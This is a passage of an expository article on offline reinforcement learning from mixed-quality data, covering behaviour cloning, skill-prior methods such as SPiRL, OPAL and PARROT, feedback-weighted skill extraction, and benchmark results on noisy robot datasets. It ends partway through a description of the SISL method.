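# Offline reinforcement learning from suboptimal data: why behaviour extracted without feedback can fail

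## Learning behaviour from a fixed dataset of mixed quality

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a fixed record of past behaviour, without being able to try actions out as it learns. The record may contain a robot's movements, a hospital's treatment histories or a sales chatbot's logs. It usually mixes skilled attempts with clumsy and failed ones, and some of the skilled attempts served a different purpose. Most methods for learning from such a mixture rely on some signal of how well each attempt went. Without that signal, the program can learn only from the behaviour itself.

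### States, actions and rewards

One common test for these methods is a simulated kitchen introduced in *Relay Policy Learning* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2019). A robot arm stands among a microwave, a kettle, cabinets, a light switch and oven knobs. Suppose its task is to open the microwave.

In the current version, as documented in the Farama Foundation's *Franka Kitchen*, the program receives 59 numbers from the simulator at each step. These numbers, called the *state*, give the positions and velocities of the robot's joints and of the movable objects in the kitchen. The program returns an *action*, which consists of nine velocities, one for each of the arm's seven joints and the gripper's two fingers. The simulator then computes the next state, and this repeats for at most 280 steps.

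A *reward* is a number that scores a single step. In the microwave task, it is 1 at the step when the door opens and 0 at every other step. Because the reward is so sparse, an arm that grasps the handle and then slips scores the same as an arm that never moves.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a | s). Running a policy from a starting state produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on the field, write the probability of a trajectory as a product:

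p(τ) = d₀(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

Here d₀ is the distribution of starting states, and T is the dynamics of the environment, which give the probability of each next state. The learner controls only the π factors, but its early choices affect which states it reaches later. A new policy can therefore reach states that are absent from the old data, a problem called distribution shift.

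The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 does the shrinking: a reward at step t counts for γᵗ times its face value. Gupta and colleagues used γ = 0.995. At that rate, opening the door at step 100 gives a return of about 0.61, opening it at step 250 gives about 0.29, and never opening it gives 0. Discounting thus turns a bare record of success into a mild preference for speed. The goal of reinforcement learning is a policy with the highest expected return,

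J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ].

Because the reward is so rare, most algorithms also use a *value function* to estimate how promising a situation is before any reward arrives. V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under a given policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in s and following the policy from then on. They are related by the recursion Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)], where s′ is the next state. Through this recursion, the reward for opening the door raises the value of gripping the handle, and in turn the value of reaching for it. The *advantage* of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same state. When the fingers are round the handle, pulling has a positive advantage and letting go has a negative one, though both earn a reward of 0 at that step.

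### Copying the record, or improving on it

In ordinary, online reinforcement learning, the policy acts, the algorithm updates it on the results, and the updated policy acts again. This loop can be slow, expensive or dangerous. Levine and colleagues give the example of medicine, where no clinician would let a half-trained policy treat patients, but years of treatment histories already exist. They add that reusing data is appealing even where practice is safe. For example, a cooking robot learning a new dish could draw on everything it had recorded for earlier ones.

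In offline reinforcement learning (offline RL), the learner does not interact with the environment. It receives an *offline dataset*, a fixed record it cannot add to, and must find the policy that will earn the highest return when run. Whatever produced the record is called the *behaviour policy*, π_β. It may be one person, one program or a mix of several people and programs, and the learner often does not know which. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente et al., 2026) describes a current format for such datasets, in which each episode stores observations, actions and rewards, along with flags that show whether it ended because the task was over or because time ran out.

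*Behaviour cloning* (BC) is the simpler way to learn from a fixed dataset. It trains a policy by supervised learning to predict the recorded action in each state, and does not use rewards.

| | Behaviour cloning | Offline RL |
|---|---|---|
| Receives | States and the actions taken in them | States, actions, rewards and the states that followed |
| Optimises | The average log-probability that the policy gives to the recorded actions | The expected return J(π) when the policy runs in the environment |

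In the simplest form of cloning, the policy takes action a in state s with the same frequency as in the dataset. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) uses this form for its theory. Say the data contain 100 visits to a state where the gripper holds the microwave handle, and the arm pulls in 60 of them and lets go in the other 40. The clone will pull with probability 0.6, whether pulling or letting go is the right move. Offline RL aims to outperform the behaviour policy rather than match it, so it needs the rewards to determine which actions are better.

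### How data fall short

A dataset is *suboptimal* when some or all of the behaviour in it falls short of the best possible for the task. This depends on the task, since moving the kettle smoothly and quickly is expert behaviour for one task but wastes 280 steps in another. Data can be suboptimal in several different ways.

In some datasets, the actor knows what to do but does it slowly or shakily. For *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), six people steered robot arms by remote control, two of them experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. The weaker operators took longer to finish. On a task of fitting a square nut over a rod, plain cloning succeeded 59% of the time after 100 demonstrations from the experienced pair, and 22% after 100 from the inexperienced pair. Pooling the two sets gave 47%, so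 doubling the data with clumsy examples made the clone worse. A cloned policy with a memory of recent observations improved, from 66% on the good data alone to 73% on the pool. Whether clumsy data help or hurt evidently depends partly on the model that learns from them.

**A mixture of experts and random actors.** Wang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Skill Preferences*, built a noisy kitchen dataset from 601 expert trajectories and 601 in which a random policy moved the arm. The behaviour policy of such a dataset is a weighted average,

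π_β(a | s) = w(s) · π_expert(a | s) + (1 − w(s)) · π_random(a | s),

where w(s) is the share of visits to state s that come from the expert. The share varies from state to state. If all trajectories start from the same pose, it is one half there; at the microwave handle it should be much higher, because an arm that moves at random rarely arrives. Milder mixtures are common in benchmarks. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, which Younis and colleagues still call the default benchmark for offline RL, include sets that are half expert data and half the output of a partly trained or random policy.

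In **failed attempts**, the actor tries to do the task but does not complete it. A failure can still contain a long stretch of good behaviour, such as a perfect approach to the handle before the slip. *Potential-Guided Flow Matching for Vision-Language-Action Policy Improvement* (2026) pairs 200 expert demonstrations per task with 100 attempts by a pretrained robot model, and those attempts range from full success through partial completion to failure. Mandlekar and colleagues made a small diagnostic dataset with one successful and one failed human trajectory from every starting position. Two standard offline RL algorithms, given a reward that distinguished success from failure, solved the task only 45% and 6% of the time. Plain cloning, which ignored the reward, solved it 64% of the time.

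**Competent behaviour aimed at another task.** Gupta and colleagues recorded 400 sequences in virtual reality, each showing a person handling four things in the kitchen. They describe the data as "play", meaning purposeful activity with no particular test task in mind. Fu and colleagues drew three datasets from these recordings for a target task of four set steps. The "complete" set shows all the steps in order. In the "partial" set, some trajectories solve the task and the rest do other things. The "mixed" set has no trajectory that solves the whole task, although its motions are deliberate and mostly sound. The learner therefore has to assemble a solution from pieces, which Fu and colleagues call *stitching*. For example, a learner given one recorded path from A to B and another from B to C can work out how to get from A to C.

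A dataset's quality can also vary, and some regions of the state space may have only low-quality actions. In *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Wibault, Goldie and colleagues (2026) count this among the field's key difficulties. Most offline algorithms keep the policy close to the data, which harms the policy in those regions.

Real datasets tend to contain behaviour of several kinds at once. Experts' time costs money, while a scripted controller can produce mediocre attempts unattended, and Kumar and colleagues note that suboptimal demonstrations are often much easier to get. Much data also comes from passive logging, such as a car filming its daily trips or a website recording its visitors, and the recorded behaviour was not aimed at the task a researcher later studies. Wang and colleagues consider clean sets of relevant expert demonstrations highly unlikely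 to exist in real-world settings.

Engineers also sometimes add imperfect data on purpose. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, reports that human demonstrations alone can easily get a robot to succeed about half the time, but that getting it to succeed every time is much harder. Its training method therefore adds human corrections and data from the robot's own practice. A robot that fails half its attempts will add many failures to its dataset as it practises.

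### Feedback, and when it enters

*Feedback*, in the broad sense, is any signal about which behaviour in the data is good. It includes rewards, labels that mark whole trajectories as successes, and a person's judgement that one of two attempts was better. A set of examples marked as expert also counts, even if nobody has scored anything in it. Behaviour cloning on expert demonstrations therefore relies on feedback, because somebody chose the experts and threw out the bad demonstrations, and that selection works as a label on every trajectory that remains. Wang and colleagues propose human feedback as a replacement for the labour of curating clean data.

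Feedback can enter at two moments, and their method uses both. During extraction, a teacher labels 10% of the trajectories in the mixed kitchen dataset, about 120 of them, as structured or noisy. A classifier learns from these labels and then weights all the trajectories while the algorithm fits a set of *skills*, short sequences of actions that a higher-level policy can later pick as single units. In the second phase the robot practises a particular task with those skills, and the teacher compares pairs of its attempts according to which made more progress. (A program played the teacher in both phases.)

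A label of "structured" means that the arm was doing something deliberate, and would apply equally to opening the microwave and to moving the kettle. Only the comparisons made during practice show that the current task is to open the microwave. Practice also produces new experience, so an agent that receives feedback at that point is no longer learning strictly offline. In the first phase, the agent has only the dataset and whatever labels come with it.

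"Extraction" has two meanings in this literature. *Behaviour extraction* means fitting a policy, a set of skills, or a *behaviour prior* (a generative model of the actions or skills likely in each state) to the dataset. It can run without rewards, and it is *unweighted* when every trajectory counts equally in the fit. *Policy extraction* is a narrower step. Wibault and colleagues describe offline RL as a two-stage procedure in which the algorithm first learns a value function and then extracts a policy from it. Since a value function estimates future reward, policy extraction can begin only after some form of reward is available.

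Extracting good behaviour from a mixed dataset is hard when there is no feedback. The trajectories come from several sources, some good at the task and some not, and the dataset contains no rewards, no labels and no record of which source produced which trajectory. A learner can estimate the overall behaviour policy, which is the left-hand side of the weighted average above, but the useful part is only one term on the right. To recover that term, the learner would have to separate the sources and then choose the right one to copy.

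## How behaviour priors and skills are extracted from unlabelled data

One family of methods postpones that choice by fitting a generative model to the whole dataset, good and bad behaviour together, and later using a task's reward to identify which parts of the model are useful. According to *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026), most skill discovery methods are still unsupervised, and they often fit an encoder and a decoder to demonstrations or to an agent's logged experience.

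Three versions appeared in 2020. Pertsch, Lee and Lim (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors*, presented SPiRL, short for skill-prior reinforcement learning. Ajay, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *OPAL*, developed a similar method mainly for learners that cannot practise. Singh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *PARROT*, modelled single actions instead of skills. As Wang and colleagues describe them, all three choose the model p that maximises the likelihood of the recorded actions:

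E_D[ log p(a_t, …, a_{t+H−1} | s_t) ]

Here E_D is an average over the dataset, and p is the probability the model assigns to the next H recorded actions, given the starting state. PARROT is the case H = 1. The formula does not depend on how well the actions turned out.

### A trajectory autoencoder

SPiRL and OPAL both build p from an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which one compresses its input to a short code and the other rebuilds the input from that code.

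1. The algorithm cuts the trajectories into segments of H steps. Ajay and colleagues used H = 10, so a kitchen episode of 280 steps would give 28 segments laid end to end.
2. An encoder takes a whole segment τ = (s₀, a₀, …, s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}) and returns a distribution over codes, e(z | τ). A code z is a list of eight numbers, and the encoder gives a mean and a spread for each.
3. The algorithm draws a code from this distribution, and a decoder tries to recover the actions. At each step it receives z and the current state, and returns a distribution over actions, p(a_t | s_t, z). With z held fixed, the decoder is a small policy of its own, which might reach for a handle or turn a knob.
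4. A third network, the prior ρ(z | s₀), predicts the code from the first state of the segment alone.

The networks train together on one loss, averaged over all segments:

L = E_{z∼e(z|τ)}[ −Σₜ log p(a_t | s_t, z) ] + β · KL( e(z | τ) ‖ ρ(z | s₀) )

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is small when the code carries enough information for the decoder to give the recorded actions a high probability. If the decoder's output is a Gaussian of fixed spread, this error amounts to the squared distance between the recorded and rebuilt velocities.

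The second term, weighted by β, is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log e(z | τ) − log ρ(z | s₀) over codes drawn from the encoder. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the codes become harder to predict from the starting state. This term trains the prior to predict the encoder's codes. It also keeps the encoder from giving every segment a code far from all the others, which would leave gaps between codes where the decoder's output is arbitrary.

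The loss is used in place of the likelihood because computing the likelihood exactly would require an integral over every possible code, ∫ ρ(z | s₀) · Πₜ p(a_t | s_t, z) dz, which takes too much computation. By Jensen's inequality, −L at β = 1 is never greater than the logarithm of that integral, so lowering L raises a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

Ajay and colleagues nevertheless set β to 0.1, because a high likelihood does not guarantee useful codes. If a single policy could have produced all the data, a decoder can reach the best possible likelihood while ignoring z, so every code produces the same behaviour. A weaker KL term penalises the encoder less for giving different segments different codes.

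SPiRL's encoder and decoder handle only actions, so once the agent has chosen a code, the decoder plays out the whole sequence without correcting for how the arm or the kettle has moved. When Pertsch and colleagues added the state to the decoder, later learning became less stable. They also split the KL term in two. One part pulls the codes towards a standard normal distribution, and the other trains the state-dependent prior without altering the encoder. They chose the direction of the second divergence so that the prior would cover all the skills recorded in a given situation.

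### Learning a new task

To learn a task, SPiRL trains a high-level policy π(z | s) by online reinforcement learning. Every H steps this policy picks a code, the decoder turns it into H actions, and the rewards earned along the way add up to a single reward r̃. The policy maximises

J = E[ Σ ( r̃(s, z) − α · KL( π(z | s) ‖ ρ(z | s) ) ) ]

where the sum runs over the successive choices of code. The KL term penalises the policy for straying from the prior. For example, a gripper that holds a kettle's handle is more likely to lift than to sweep in the recorded data, so the policy tries lifting first. The weight α adjusts itself: it rises when the divergence exceeds a set target and falls when the divergence is below it. In the kitchen, an agent with the same kind of skills but no prior only rarely managed to move an object.

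For a single choice with known values, the best policy under this objective has a simple form:

π(z | s) ∝ ρ(z | s) · exp( Q(s, z) / α )

The agent can still favour a code that is rare under the prior if the code's value Q is high enough, but it has to try the code first to learn that value.

Skills shorten a long task because the agent makes fewer decisions. With 10-step skills, it chooses 28 codes instead of 280 actions in a 280-step episode, so the value of a reward at the end has to propagate back through a tenth as many steps. Ajay and colleagues also bound how much worse than the data the learned policy can be. In their bound, skills of length H replace one factor of 1/(1 − γ) with 1/(1 − γᴴ). At γ = 0.99 and H = 10, that factor falls from 100 to about 10.5.

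In their experiments, a simulated four-legged robot was trained on recordings of undirected walks and then had to cross a maze. It succeeded 81% of the time with ten-step skills and 55% with one-step codes. The same offline RL algorithm without any codes reached 54%, so nearly all the gain came from grouping actions over time.

When skills have a fixed length, the agent cannot switch skills partway through one. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *NBDI*, give the example of a maze, where a fixed-length skill can carry the agent straight past a crossroads. Their method ends a skill early when the current state and action are unusual in the data, which often happens at crossroads and after a finished subtask. In *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026), an AI agent instead proposes the boundaries between skills and groups segments that perform the same operation. Both methods start from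 demonstrations of competent behaviour, so they improve how the data is divided into skills but do not address the problem of mixed quality.

### What each method assumed about its data

| | SPiRL | OPAL | PARROT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A code stands for | A fixed sequence of actions | A short policy that responds to the state | One action |
| How the agent learns a new task | Online, with a KL penalty | Mainly offline, from segments with rewards | Online, without a KL penalty |
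| Data in the main experiments | Planned maze runs, scripted block stacking, human kitchen recordings | Undirected maze walks, human kitchen recordings | Scripted grasps and placements that succeeded |

PARROT uses an invertible network f, which turns a noise vector z and a state into an action, a = f(z; s). Because f also runs backwards, the likelihood needs no bound:

p(a | s) = p_z( f⁻¹(a; s) ) · | det ∂f⁻¹(a; s)/∂a |

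Here p_z is a standard normal distribution, and the determinant corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space. A new policy chooses z instead of a, and starts by drawing z from p_z, so its first random attempts resemble the data. Some z exists for every action, so the agent can in principle do anything, but an action absent from the data may need a very improbable z. When Singh and colleagues trained the prior only on grasping, the agent scored close to zero on tasks that also required the robot to let go, because the data never showed the gripper opening.

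The assumption about quality is strongest in PARROT. Singh and colleagues assume near-optimal trajectories from tasks related to the new one. They generated attempts with randomised scripts and kept only those that ended with a successful grasp or rearrangement. The resulting 50,000 trajectories carry no rewards, but filtering them by success is a form of feedback, with one bit per attempt applied before training. Singh and colleagues call near-optimality a mild requirement because every trajectory is optimal for some reward function, but random movements are optimal only for reward functions that nobody would set as a task.

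SPiRL requires less of its data, which need no rewards, task labels or complete solutions to the new task, and may even come from agents exploring on their own. In the main experiments, though, all the behaviour was purposeful. Pertsch and colleagues used 85,000 maze runs by a planner, 37,000 block-stacking sequences by a noisy script, and Gupta and colleagues' kitchen recordings.

OPAL also extracts its skills without labels, but its guarantee of good performance depends on the data. Suppose several behaviour policies produced the dataset. Ajay and colleagues call the optimal policy *ζ-common* if, on average over those policies, its segments lie within a distance ζ of theirs. The distance is total variation, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The bound on the lost return then includes the term

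2ζR_max / ((1 − γᴴ)(1 − γ))

where R_max is the largest possible reward for one step. No policy can lose more than 2R_max/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only if ζ is below 1 − γᴴ, or about 0.10 at γ = 0.99 and H = 10. In a dataset that is half optimal and half random, ζ is close to 0.5. The theorem promises nothing there, although it does not predict failure either. Its proof compares the optimal policy with codes drawn in the proportions of the data, and a high-level policy that picks its codes well could do much better.

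### Why maximum likelihood keeps the bad behaviour

In any state s, the average log-likelihood of a model p equals a constant minus KL( π_β(· | s) ‖ p(· | s) ), where π_β is the behaviour policy. The divergence is zero only when p matches π_β, so the best-scoring model reproduces the mixture of behaviour in the data. Suppose half the segments from some state are competent and half are random, and the two kinds never look alike. A model that puts probability w on the competent kind scores ½ log w + ½ log(1 − w), apart from a constant. The score is −0.69 at w = 0.5 and −1.20 at w = 0.9. Training therefore moves w towards 0.5, even though a model with w = 0.9 would act better.

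The same holds for a prior over codes. If a fraction w(s) of the segments in state s are competent, the best prior gives their codes a total weight of w(s) and the codes of the rest 1 − w(s). SPiRL's prior is a single Gaussian, so it cannot represent two separate clusters and has to spread over both of them and the region between them.

The longer the task, the more likely the prior is to produce at least one incompetent segment. If a task needs ten competent segments in a row, and each segment sampled from the prior has the same chance q of being competent, the chance of success is q¹⁰.

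| Competent share q | Chance of ten in a row | Average number of attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1,024 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 35 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 3 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 1.1 |

A dataset in which nine segments in ten are good thus yields an agent that fails about two times in three.

The calculation is too simple in several ways. For example, it assumes one attempt per episode, but an episode may be long enough for more. If bad segments did no lasting harm, a kitchen episode with 28 segments would contain ten good segments in a row about 1% of the time at q = 0.5, ten times the figure in the table.

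More importantly, q changes from state to state, and in a half-random dataset it rises on the way from the starting pose to the microwave handle. If q is 0.5 for the first segment, 0.8 for the second, 0.95 for the third and 0.99 for the other seven, the chance of ten in a row is about 35%, even though half the trajectories are random.

The same effect hurts an agent that has left the experts' path. After one bad segment, the arm may end up in a region that only random trajectories visited, where q could be 0.1 or less, and the prior then produces more random motion. The overall share of good data therefore predicts an agent's performance poorly, and the share at the states where mistakes begin and the states they lead to matters more.

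### Whether the high-level policy can avoid bad codes

The argument so far depends on the agent sampling from the prior. The high-level policy learns from rewards, so it may soon stop choosing codes that produce nothing useful. The penalty for diverging from the prior would not prevent this. Sampling only from the better half of the prior gives a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69, and Pertsch and colleagues set the target for their robot tasks at 5. A policy could stay within that target while using only 1/148 of the prior's probability.

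The high-level policy can select good behaviour only if that behaviour has its own codes. In the kitchen environment, SPiRL compresses ten actions of nine velocities each, or 90 numbers, into a code z of ten numbers. The decoder can reconstruct a smooth reach well from this code, but random motion does not compress, so the decoder can at best return a rough average of it. This difference may help separate deliberate segments from random ones. Separation is harder when good and bad segments look alike, as with a firm grasp and one that is about to slip. If the decoder ignores z, as it can when one policy explains all the data, the high-level policy's choice of code has no effect.

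The agent must also find the good codes by trying them. Until it receives its first reward, the penalty keeps the policy near the prior, so it continues to draw bad codes as often as they occur in the data. At q = 0.5, the first success would take about a thousand episodes, which is feasible in a simulator. But if only half the competent segments are relevant to the task, an agent with clean data needs about a thousand episodes, and an agent with half-random data needs about a million (0.25¹⁰ is roughly one in a million). Under these assumptions, the noise makes the search 2¹⁰ times longer, regardless of what else makes it difficult.

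Rewards for partial progress shorten the search considerably. SPiRL's kitchen task rewards each finished subtask, so the agent can learn the microwave subtask before the kettle one. A better skill library also helps. *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) describes a robot that searches over learned behaviours that already work at individual stages of a task. Without new human demonstrations, its policy improved on all four test tasks and outperformed the skills chained together. A library extracted from a half-random dataset may lack such competent behaviours.

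The survey *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) still listed data with random actions as an open difficulty for skill extraction. Experimental results on such data range from usable block-stacking skills (Pertsch and colleagues) to complete failure (Wang and colleagues).

OPAL's offline version avoids the search. It runs the encoder over segments that include rewards and stores each one as a starting state, a code, a total reward and the state that followed. An offline RL algorithm then learns the high-level policy from these records. Because the records include the poor returns of bad codes, the policy can learn to avoid those codes without trying them, but this requires data with reward labels.

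## Experiments on skills extracted from noisy data, with and without feedback

The complete failure occurred on the kitchen dataset of 601 expert and 601 random trajectories. Wang and colleagues' method, Skill Preferences (SkiP), fits an autoencoder much like SPiRL's but gives more weight to segments that look deliberate. To test whether the weighting mattered, they removed it and left the rest of the method unchanged.

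### From 120 labels to a weight for every segment

The teacher's 120 or so labels take the form y = 1 for a structured trajectory and y = 0 for a noisy one. For a segment τ, the classifier trained on them returns P(τ), the probability that the segment is structured, and its training maximises

y · log P(τ) + (1 − y) · log( 1 − P(τ) )

over the labelled data. It can then score the roughly 1,080 trajectories that have no label.

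The weight comes from an optimisation problem. Wang and colleagues want a prior p that favours segments with a high score ω but stays close to p̄, the behaviour in the dataset:

maximise E_p[ ω(τ) ] subject to KL( p ‖ p̄ ) ≤ δ

In any one state, this amounts to maximising

Σ p(a) · ω(a) − T · Σ p(a) · log( p(a) / p̄(a) )

where a stands for a whole sequence of actions and T is the price of diverging from the data. A tighter limit δ means a higher T. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, the derivative with respect to p(a) has to equal the same constant for every a. This makes ω(a) − T · log( p(a) / p̄(a) ) a constant too, and solving for p(a) gives

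p*(a | s) = p̄(a | s) · exp( ω(a) / T ) / Z(s)

where Z(s) rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The best high-level policy under SPiRL's KL penalty has the same form, with the prior in place of the data and the value Q in place of the score.

The remaining step is to turn p* into a neural network. The network with the smallest divergence KL( p* ‖ p ) is the one that gives the highest average log-probability to action sequences drawn from p*. Since p* is only a reweighted version of the data, the algorithm can compute this average on the dataset itself by multiplying each segment by its weight:

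E_D[ exp( ω(τ) / T ) · log p(a | s) ]

This version leaves out Z(s), so states where most segments score badly have less influence on the network. SkiP sets ω(τ) = log P(τ), so the weight becomes exp(log P(τ) / T), which equals P(τ)^(1/T). At T = 1 the weight is P(τ), and SkiP multiplies both terms of the autoencoder loss by it.

Suppose a state has equal numbers of expert and random segments, and the classifier gives them P = 0.99 and P = 0.01. At T = 1, the expert segments' share of the total weight is

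0.5 · 0.99 / ( 0.5 · 0.99 + 0.5 · 0.01 ) = 0.99

The network therefore learns from a dataset that is effectively 99% expert. In the earlier calculation with ten segments in a row, this would raise the chance of success from 0.1% to 90%. The expert share would be 91% at T = 2 and 99.99% at T = 0.5.

A low temperature can compensate for an underconfident classifier. If P is 0.8 for expert segments and 0.2 for random ones, the expert share is 80% at T = 1 and 94% at T = 0.5. But a low temperature cannot correct confident mistakes. If the classifier gives 5% of the random segments a score of 0.99, the expert share never rises above about 95%, however low T is.

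The teacher labels whole trajectories, but the weights apply to segments. This is not a problem in SkiP's dataset, because the random policy acts randomly throughout each trajectory. If the data included failed attempts, a bad label would also reduce the weight of any good segments before the mistake.

### Removing the weights

After extraction, the agent practises six tasks that require one, two or three subtasks in a row. Its reward comes from a model that learns from the teacher's comparisons of its attempts, and it has no access to the true reward. Most tasks took between 300 and 1,000 comparisons, several times the number of labels used for extraction. Wang and colleagues suspect that telling structured motion from noise in a fixed dataset is easier than judging progress in a stream of new attempts.

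In the ablation, both versions of SkiP extracted skills from the same mixed dataset and used the same preference reward during practice. They differed only in whether the loss weighted segments by P or equally.

The unweighted skills solved none of the six tasks. The weighted skills solved most of them, and on five they eventually matched a reference system, SPiRL with expert demonstrations and the true reward.

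Feedback during practice therefore did not make up for its absence during extraction. The rarity of the reward cannot fully explain this failure, since the teacher gives credit for any progress towards the finished state. But the teacher can only compare attempts that the agent makes, and if the agent only flails, the reward model learns little from the comparisons. The unweighted version may have failed because none of its codes could open a microwave, or because the agent never found the codes that could. The ablation does not distinguish between these explanations.

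Clean data were not enough to solve most of the tasks either. Wang and colleagues tested two agents that chose single actions instead of skills. One cloned the expert data and then learned from preferences, and the other used the true reward and a single-step prior learned from the expert data. SkiP outperformed both, even though its data were half random.

They also tried a simpler kind of feedback during practice, in which the teacher reported only whether a subtask was complete. With the same weighted skills and the same number of queries, this did worse than preferences on five of the six tasks. Giving SkiP three times as many labels made little difference.

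The evidence is narrow. A program supplied all the labels, whereas a person would make some mistakes. The noise came from a random policy, which is probably the easiest bad behaviour to recognise. A hesitant demonstration or a grasp about to slip would be harder for both the teacher and the classifier to spot. All six tasks were in one simulated kitchen, the learning curves average three runs with different random seeds, and the only mixture tested was half and half. No method of removing the random motion without labels was tested.

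### How much noise the skills tolerate

In *Self-Improving Skill Learning for Robust Skill-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Bae and colleagues (2025) varied the noise in data for meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent practises a set of training tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly. For the kitchen, they cloned a policy from human demonstrations and used it to record a million steps on 25 tasks. They then made noisier datasets by adding a random error with standard deviation σ to each of the policy's actions.

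The table gives the number of subtasks completed, out of four, on new test tasks. SPiRL extracts skills without weights, as does SiMPL, which adds meta-learning to SPiRL's skills. Lee and colleagues' method, SISL, keeps refining the skills during practice. All three receive true task rewards once they start to practise.

| Data for skill extraction | SPiRL | SiMPL | SISL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3.11 | 3.40 | 3.97 |
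| Expert, a tenth of the data | 2.37 | 2.56 | 3.28 |
| Noise, σ = 0.1 | 3.37 | 3.76 | 3.91 |
| Noise, σ = 0.2 | 2.06 | 2.18 | 3.73 |
| Noise, σ = 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 3.48 |
| Mediocre policy (about 2 subtasks) | 2.62 | 3.17 | 3.77 |
| 25% of actions random | 0.80 | 0.77 | 3.42 |
| 50% of actions random | 0.14 | 0.04 | 3.26 |
| All actions random | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1.68 |

A little noise did not harm SPiRL's performance. The apparent gain at σ = 0.1 is smaller than the spread between runs (about 0.3). With more noise, the score fell steeply, and at σ = 0.3 the agent had lost almost three quarters of it. With entirely random data, the agent completed almost nothing, much like the unweighted skills in the SkiP ablation.

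Data from a mediocre policy were far less harmful than random actions. The policy completed about two subtasks per episode, and the agent that learned from its behaviour completed 2.62. A policy that completes half the subtasks still demonstrates half the skills, which the high-level policy can recombine.

Removing expert data also lowered SPiRL's score much less than corrupting it. SPiRL scored 3.11 with half of the expert data and 2.37 with a tenth, but only 0.80 when a quarter of the actions were random. A filter can therefore be useful even if it discards many good segments along with the bad ones. This helps explain why SkiP could match a system with clean data, even though its weighting sacrificed half of the dataset.

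However, filtering depends on the data containing clean segments. SkiP's dataset had 601 intact expert trajectories. When each action has a 25% chance of being random, only 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%, of ten-step segments contain no random action. A million steps, divided into 100,000 segments, would then include about 5,600 clean ones. At 50%, the share falls to 0.1%, or about 100 segments. Two datasets with the same number of random actions can therefore differ greatly in how much a weighting can recover from them.

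### Why precise tasks suffer more

Lee and colleagues repeated the test in three other environments. In Office, a robot arm puts objects into containers. In Maze2D, a ball has to reach a goal, and in AntMaze a four-legged robot does the same. They used much larger errors in the mazes, with σ between 0.5 and 1.5, than in Kitchen and Office, where σ was between 0.1 and 0.3. SPiRL's scores were as follows:

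| Environment (maximum score) | Expert | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen (4) | 3.11 | 3.37 | 2.06 | 0.83 |
| Office (8) | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Maze2D (1) | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| AntMaze (1) | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

In Maze2D, even the highest noise did not hurt performance. A ball that drifts off course can steer back, and errors in different directions partly cancel out. Ten pushes of strength 1 in the same direction add up to 10, while ten independent errors with σ = 1.5 typically add up to about 1.5 · √10, or 4.7, so the ball still moves broadly the right way.

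Errors have less chance to cancel during a grasp. Suppose a grasp succeeds only if each of the kitchen robot's nine velocities is within 0.3 of its intended value at one particular step. If the errors are normally distributed, all nine are close enough 98% of the time at σ = 0.1, 28% at σ = 0.2 and 3% at σ = 0.3. The tolerance is invented, but SPiRL's scores in the kitchen show a similarly sharp fall. A missed grasp also spoils the rest of the recording, because a controller that never grasps the handle cannot demonstrate opening the door. In Lee and colleagues' microwave test, skills from expert data opened the door, but skills from noisy data failed even to grasp the handle.

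SPiRL's average score was higher with low noise than with expert data in all four environments. Lee and colleagues attribute this to wider coverage. Their expert maze data followed a limited number of routes and left parts of the map empty. Mild noise pushed the agent off these routes without stopping it from reaching its goals. The range of states and actions in the data grew by about 7% in Maze2D and 5% in AntMaze. With more noise, many trajectories no longer reached the goal.

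Skills extracted from noisy maze data can still fail. Kim and colleagues, whose method for ending skills early assumes expert demonstrations, also tested it on worse data, which they generated by cloning a mediocre maze policy and adding random errors to its actions. SPiRL never reached the goal with σ = 0.5 or σ = 0.75, although σ = 0.5 was harmless in Lee and colleagues' maze. The results probably differ because of where the data came from. Lee and colleagues added noise to a controller that could already navigate the maze, whereas Kim and colleagues started from an imperfect copy and observed that its data increasingly clustered around the starting point as the noise rose. Skills from such data may move the agent competently near the start but be useless further on.

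In the same test, changing how the data were cut into skills improved extraction without feedback. Kim and colleagues' method ended skills at unusual states and actions, which it identified without labels or rewards. Their agent reached the goal 28% of the time at the lower noise level and 22% at the higher one, so most attempts still failed.

### Repairing skills through practice

SISL's score was only about an eighth lower with the noisiest data than with expert data, but SISL uses more feedback than SkiP during extraction. In the kitchen, it receives rewards on 25 training tasks and collects new experience.

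1. For each training task, an additional policy explores near the recorded behaviour. It receives the task's rewards and a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, and a penalty keeps it close to the best trajectories found so far.
2. A buffer stores the trajectories with the highest returns.
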